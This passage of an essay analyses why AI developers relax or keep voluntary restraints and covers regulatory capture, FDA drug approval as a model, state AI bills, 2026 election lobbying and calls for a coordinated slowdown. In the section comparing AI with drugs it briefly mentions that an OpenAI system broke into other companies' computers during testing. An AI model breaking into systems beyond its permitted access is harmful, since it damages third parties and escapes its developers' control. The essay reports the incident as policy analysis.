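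Government pressure matters most for military use. It did not change Anthropic's two exceptions, but it made them expensive to keep, and any other developer negotiating with the Pentagon could see this. The government also influenced the safety frameworks, less visibly, by not regulating. The absence of regulation was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping promises it could not keep alone, though the same government had been asking companies for such promises in 2023.

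The most defensible reason to relax a restraint is evidence that the risk is lower than it seemed, and such evidence justified much of the relaxation of the rules on recombinant DNA. It does not explain why AI developers relaxed their own restraints, since none of them has shown that the danger is smaller than it seemed in 2023. Anthropic said that its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Evidence has mainly led developers to exercise more restraint, as when OpenAI stopped training for a while because of a real break-in.

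Restraint can also benefit the firm that practices it, which makes all these explanations harder to tell apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the decision rule, a firm that abstains avoids the penalty P and may also gain a further benefit.

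Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it happens but doubts that it is enough. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which misleads its rivals about what attracts staff. More seriously, a company that has to stay near the front to influence its rivals also pushes them to go faster. Mowshowitz also thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He describes Anthropic's record as mixed, since it sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

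A bonus of this kind can support only restraint that staff and customers notice and value. They can see that a company has refused a contract, but they cannot easily see how well it guards its weights, which may be one reason most companies scored so badly on that commitment. A company that claims to be careful can also lose its good reputation. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. This criticism came from people the company had long regarded as allies and had recruited from, and it may have contributed to the decision to delay.

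### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these promises have had the same weakness as Responsible Care in its early years, because the company that made the promise also judged whether it had kept it. In 2024 Anthropic reported some lapses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, but outsiders could not tell whether the list was complete. Under the version of February 2026, Anthropic must get external review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund remarked that it would "effectively be grading its own homework". An amendment in April let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review as well.

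Since October 2026, six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have worked inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

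With access to internal data, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration. METR measured the rate of progress, which is much closer to what people worry about than the lists of practices that auditors of chemical companies checked.

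Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since other companies would value knowing how one of them sped up its research. But it means competition limits outside checks on developers as well as the promises developers make, because readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

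Evaluators could also reassure the companies about one another. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, two rivals can sustain a joint slowdown if each can quickly detect that the other has broken it. By the same logic, Anthropic promises in its policy to match its competitors' safeguards only when it has strong evidence of what those safeguards are. Evaluators could supply that evidence without revealing trade secrets if they were placed at every frontier developer, not only Anthropic and OpenAI, and were allowed to report a breach within days.

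METR's evaluators also have access only because Anthropic chose to grant it, and a company under enough pressure could narrow that access or end it. Unlike inspectors of American nuclear plants, they have no insurer or licensing authority to back them up. An evaluator who finds that an AI developer has broken a commitment can publish the finding, subject to redactions, but cannot stop the next training run.

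## What happens to AI regulation when the gains are concentrated

A government could forbid a training run, which no evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI can do. But economists and political scientists have long doubted that governments will use such powers against an industry with a lot to lose.

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few firms can organise more easily than the public. Suppose a rule would bring five firms $200 million a year each, or $1 billion in total, and cost 340 million Americans $5 each, or $1.7 billion in total. Each firm has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists even if the other four contribute nothing. A citizen who spends more than $5 fighting the rule loses money, and one citizen's effort will hardly affect the outcome. The firms therefore organise, most of the public does not, and the rule may pass even though it makes the country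 poorer.

George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This bending of rules or regulators to serve the industry they govern is called regulatory capture. The most useful thing a government can do for established firms is to keep newcomers out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. The theory has more trouble explaining why Congress largely deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although many of the protected firms objected.

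James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a rule depends on whether its benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many.

| Who gains from the rule | Who pays for it | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Everyone | Client politics | Protecting airlines from new competitors |
| Everyone | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | The car safety law of 1966 |
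| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| Everyone | Everyone | Majoritarian politics | Social Security pensions |

Client politics is the case that Olson and Stigler described. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest way to pass a law, because only the people who stand to lose are organised. Passing one usually takes a scandal and someone who knows how to use it, as Ralph Nader did with dangerous cars.

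### Where AI belongs

A law that made frontier developers slow down looks like a case of what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies would bear the obvious costs and everyone would share the protection. His scheme predicts long inaction until a disaster or a scandal. Senator Mark Warner described Congress similarly in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026): "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

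However, the costs of regulation may be more spread out than they look. If users receive most of the gains from generative AI, as Collis calculated, they would lose more from a delay than developers would. The benefits of regulation may also be more concentrated. A law that only large companies could afford to obey would protect them from newcomers, which makes it client politics. Organised groups are also now active on both sides, including people who live near data centres and artists whose work the models were trained on, so parts of AI regulation already look like interest-group politics.

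Wilson's categories also depend on what people think they will gain or lose, which can change even if the law doesn't, so it seems safer to classify each proposal separately. A federal law that cancelled the states' AI rules without replacing them would be client politics in almost anyone's view.

### Why the brake on drugs has held

Drug companies have as much reason as anyone to resist rules that delay their products. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, so at that level of sales each day of delay would have cost about $80 million. Yet since 1938, companies have had to submit new drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review before selling them in the United States.

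The system began as Wilson's scheme predicts. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Senator Estes Kefauver later spent years on a tougher bill, which made little progress until news spread that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug works and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

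A large enough profit can outweigh the disapproval that upholds a norm, but not a refusal by the FDA, because a refusal costs the company everything the drug would have earned. The company must also produce the evidence that the drug is safe and effective, so doubt delays the sale. Leaded petrol, by contrast, was sold for decades while doubts about its safety remained.

Approval is also valuable to the firms that get it. The FDA gives a new kind of drug at least five years before a generic competitor can rely on its data, often on top of a patent. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, put the average cost of a new drug at about $1.3 billion, including failures, and few newcomers can raise that much alone. Large drug companies complain about particular decisions but seldom ask Congress to abolish the approval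 system. Stigler's theory helps explain why this restraint has lasted, since the firms it restrains also profit from it.

Makers of dietary supplements hold few strong patents and would gain little from an approval process. In 1994, after a campaign that flooded Congress with letters from customers, they won a law that lets them sell most products without proving that they are safe or effective. Under the simplest version of the appropriability hypothesis, drugs should be regulated less strictly than supplements, because drug makers capture a larger share of the benefits, but they are regulated more strictly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the products also differ in how dangerous they are.

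The officials also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them more for harm than for delay, as with the ethics boards that review challenge trials. Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, was unsure whether this asymmetry was deliberate or a side effect of politics, where there is more to gain from assigning blame than from giving credit. Such caution has drawbacks. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them, though critics replied that part of the drop had begun earlier.

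Pressure has weakened the FDA's check on new drugs but not removed it. AIDS activists demanded faster access to treatments in the late 1980s, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the agency's reviewing. Reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one by 2017, according to Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim's *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although nearly all of its outside advisers had found the evidence inadequate.

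### How AI differs from drugs

Korzekwa was unsure whether AI's value would be easier or harder to capture than that of drugs. A drug patent outlasts an AI developer's lead, so a drug maker can more easily bear a long review. A standard FDA review takes about ten months. If a frontier model loses half its market share every twelve weeks, as the OpenRouter data suggest, it would have about 8 percent of its share left after that time. It would avoid most of that loss if its rivals had to wait too, so binding all the serious competitors is far more important for an AI licence than for a drug licence.

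A more important difference is when the danger begins. A drug in a laboratory freezer hurts nobody, so a check before sale comes in time. An AI system can do damage during testing, as it did when OpenAI's system broke into other companies' computers, and a developer can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. A law that copied the FDA and controlled only sales would miss both. Developers also cannot recall a model's published weights the way a drug company can recall a bad batch of pills.

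Drug reviewers test a fixed molecule for a stated use in patients whose health they can measure. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and there is no agreed test for whether it will stay under control. Korzekwa also raised the problem that AI regulation may be able to tolerate less failure than drug regulation. If a regulator wrongly approves one drug in a hundred, the harm is limited to the people who take it before someone notices. A single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would still not be enough.

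The last difference is political. Each country can decide which drugs its own patients may take, and when the United States is slow to approve a drug, no foreign government gains an advantage over it. Opponents of AI regulation argue that slow approval of AI would give foreign governments an advantage.

This makes the FDA's success weaker evidence for AI regulation than it first appears. The agency also built its reputation over decades that included two notorious drug disasters, and an AI regulator would start without that history. This doesn't rule out licensing frontier models, and Korzekwa suggested considering bodies like the ethics boards that judge medical research.

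### What legislators have passed and dropped

California made the first serious American attempt to regulate AI. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security".

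A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require an outside audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York followed a similar course within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53 and cut that fine to $1 million.

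Both governors accepted duties that the leading developers had mostly taken on already and avoided those that might have stopped a release. Olson would have expected this, since the companies fought hardest over the provisions that could cost them most. But a cautious governor might do the same without any lobbying when experts disagree about the danger and the industry pays a lot of tax. The two explanations are hard to separate, but under either one, the size of the companies' stake helped determine which provisions survived.

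The industry did worse when it tried to stop the states from regulating AI altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts supporters' warnings that the country would otherwise lose the race with China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Client politics should have favoured the ban, but state officials of both parties and children's safety groups objected. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but in December 2025 President Trump signed one that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned.

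In Europe, both users and makers of AI pressed for delay. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the European Union's AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws cover. The proposal did not postpone the separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. It would therefore give frontier developers less relief than banks and manufacturers, which suggests that the firms with the most concentrated gains do not always win.

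### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

AI developers began spending heavily on politics only recently. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, still far below the roughly $24 million Meta spent that year on all issues. Campaign spending soon became much larger. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million supporting or opposing AI across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), which is about ten hours of Anthropic's revenue.

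The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another main donor. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money did not go into elections.

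The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost. Other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI law is politically dangerous, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

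After that the industry's network lost momentum. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent heavily in only one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost. Voters also sided with opponents of data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

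*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending at $250 million. In races close enough for money to matter, most of it went to candidates who lost. The groups that spent it had protected their win rates by also backing candidates in safe seats.

These results do not show that voters punished the AI industry. Democrats won almost everywhere in November 2026, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). That is close to what Olson's theory predicts, because people can worry about something without organising their politics around it.

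Candidates still thought the subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It counted two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and many of the advertisements were about electricity bills or tax breaks. But campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. A worried public does not need to organise itself when politicians compete to represent it, a possibility that Olson's theory leaves out.

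The election may matter most for what Congress does next. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. This would be much closer to how drugs are regulated than SB 53 is. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, but Trump would still have to sign the bill. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, now sets a federal minimum, and California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. Proposals like these tend to lose provisions before they become law, as the RAISE Act did.

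### Developers who ask for a brake

Neither Olson nor Stigler would have expected the companies with the most to gain from AI to ask for limits on it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

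Their employers were moving the same way. That month Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the government's role in it (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Trump called such efforts a "conspiracy". At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

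In November Amodei said a law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own experimental wait, and that the government could block training or releases. On the same day Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with each developer proving its safeguards before going further. A few months earlier Brockman had been one of the main donors to the campaign against such rules.

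David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but a small company cannot. If compliance cost $30 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.04 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $60 million would pay half. A threshold removes most of this problem. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom the same cost would be at most 6 percent of revenue. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a law that covers every small custom model than against one that covers only frontier models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety campaigners also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, so the threshold will be hard to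 agree on.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Sacks had made a different objection in September. He said that if the companies thought superintelligence was dangerous, they could agree not to build it, without an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that replaced product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This would be hard in practice because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to delay their products. A company that acted alone would face the problem in Gan's model, where one laboratory's restraint achieves little.

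The worry about a cartel deserves more attention than the one about fixed costs. If a coordinated slowdown lengthened the time a typical model takes to lose half its share from 12 weeks to 18, each model would earn 50% more over its life, given the same sales at launch. A company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers would welcome that. The leading companies would also keep their positions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated strategy would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

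Dave Karpf, who is no ally of Sacks, also suspected self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described Amodei's September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The company already did much of what it wanted the law to require. Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to commercial ambition, because Anthropic had not delayed its share offering. He also doubted that the evaluators inside the company would stay independent, since people who sit next to Anthropic's employees and earn a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for jobs there. Karpf argued that bank supervisors can do similar work because the government places them in the banks and can impose heavy fines.

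The November plan meets part of this criticism, because it would require embedded evaluators by law. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and says that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would leave out these provisions, since an industry usually tries to get a single weak national standard and immunity from liability in exchange for accepting regulation.

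The plan has limits that suit Anthropic. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Strict liability is more demanding, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Hashim thinks the new Congress might consider strict liability. If it does, Anthropic's response would be better evidence of its motives than another essay, since strict liability would cost it money whatever happened to its rivals.

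In models of a race, sincere and self-interested companies often have reason to support the same rules, because a common rule also protects their own businesses from a disaster. Their motive matters mainly because it predicts which parts of a bill they will quietly try to remove. The record on this is mixed, even within one firm. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and its president helped finance Leading the Future, while many of its employees signed the July letter and forced him to take back his $25 million.

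Sacks also has interests of his own, as a technology investor. His alternative, product liability, does restrain companies, and from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats software as a product under strict liability. But liability applies after the harm has occurred, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability as well as regulation.

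### Rivalry between governments

Much of the opposition to AI laws rests on the claim that a country which slows its own developers will lose to one that does not, rather than on a defence of the companies' profits. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a message Trump wrote in September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" OpenAI had made a similar case to the government in 2025, when it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". This argument applies the replacement excuse, that someone else will do it if we don't, to a whole country. It also helps companies politically, because it presents a private gain that few voters would defend as part of national security.

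Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it holds only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation a lot, and a lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Research on environmental rules counts against the second, since it found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. The third overlooks that weaker oversight makes it easier for hostile groups to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

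The first argument can also be used against a pause, because if a lead of a few months disappears that quickly, a country that pauses for a few months may lose it altogether. Abiri would reply that such a short lead is not worth much. That is plausible for ordinary software but less so if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then grow. The evidence for the second argument comes from industries where nobody expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. A requirement to publish a safety plan would hardly slow anyone, but a 90-day wait before each new model can be used to help with research is meant to slow development.

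How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on how its rival keeps up. A rival that learns partly by distilling American models would slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Amodei accepts part of the argument about China, opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states "must not" build AI first, and wants to keep the limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but Abiri's figures give some reason to doubt that the lead is that large.

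Roussel and colleagues found that two states in this position may both keep to a pause if each trusts the other to do so. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could warn each government of an accident on the other side, but neither could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.
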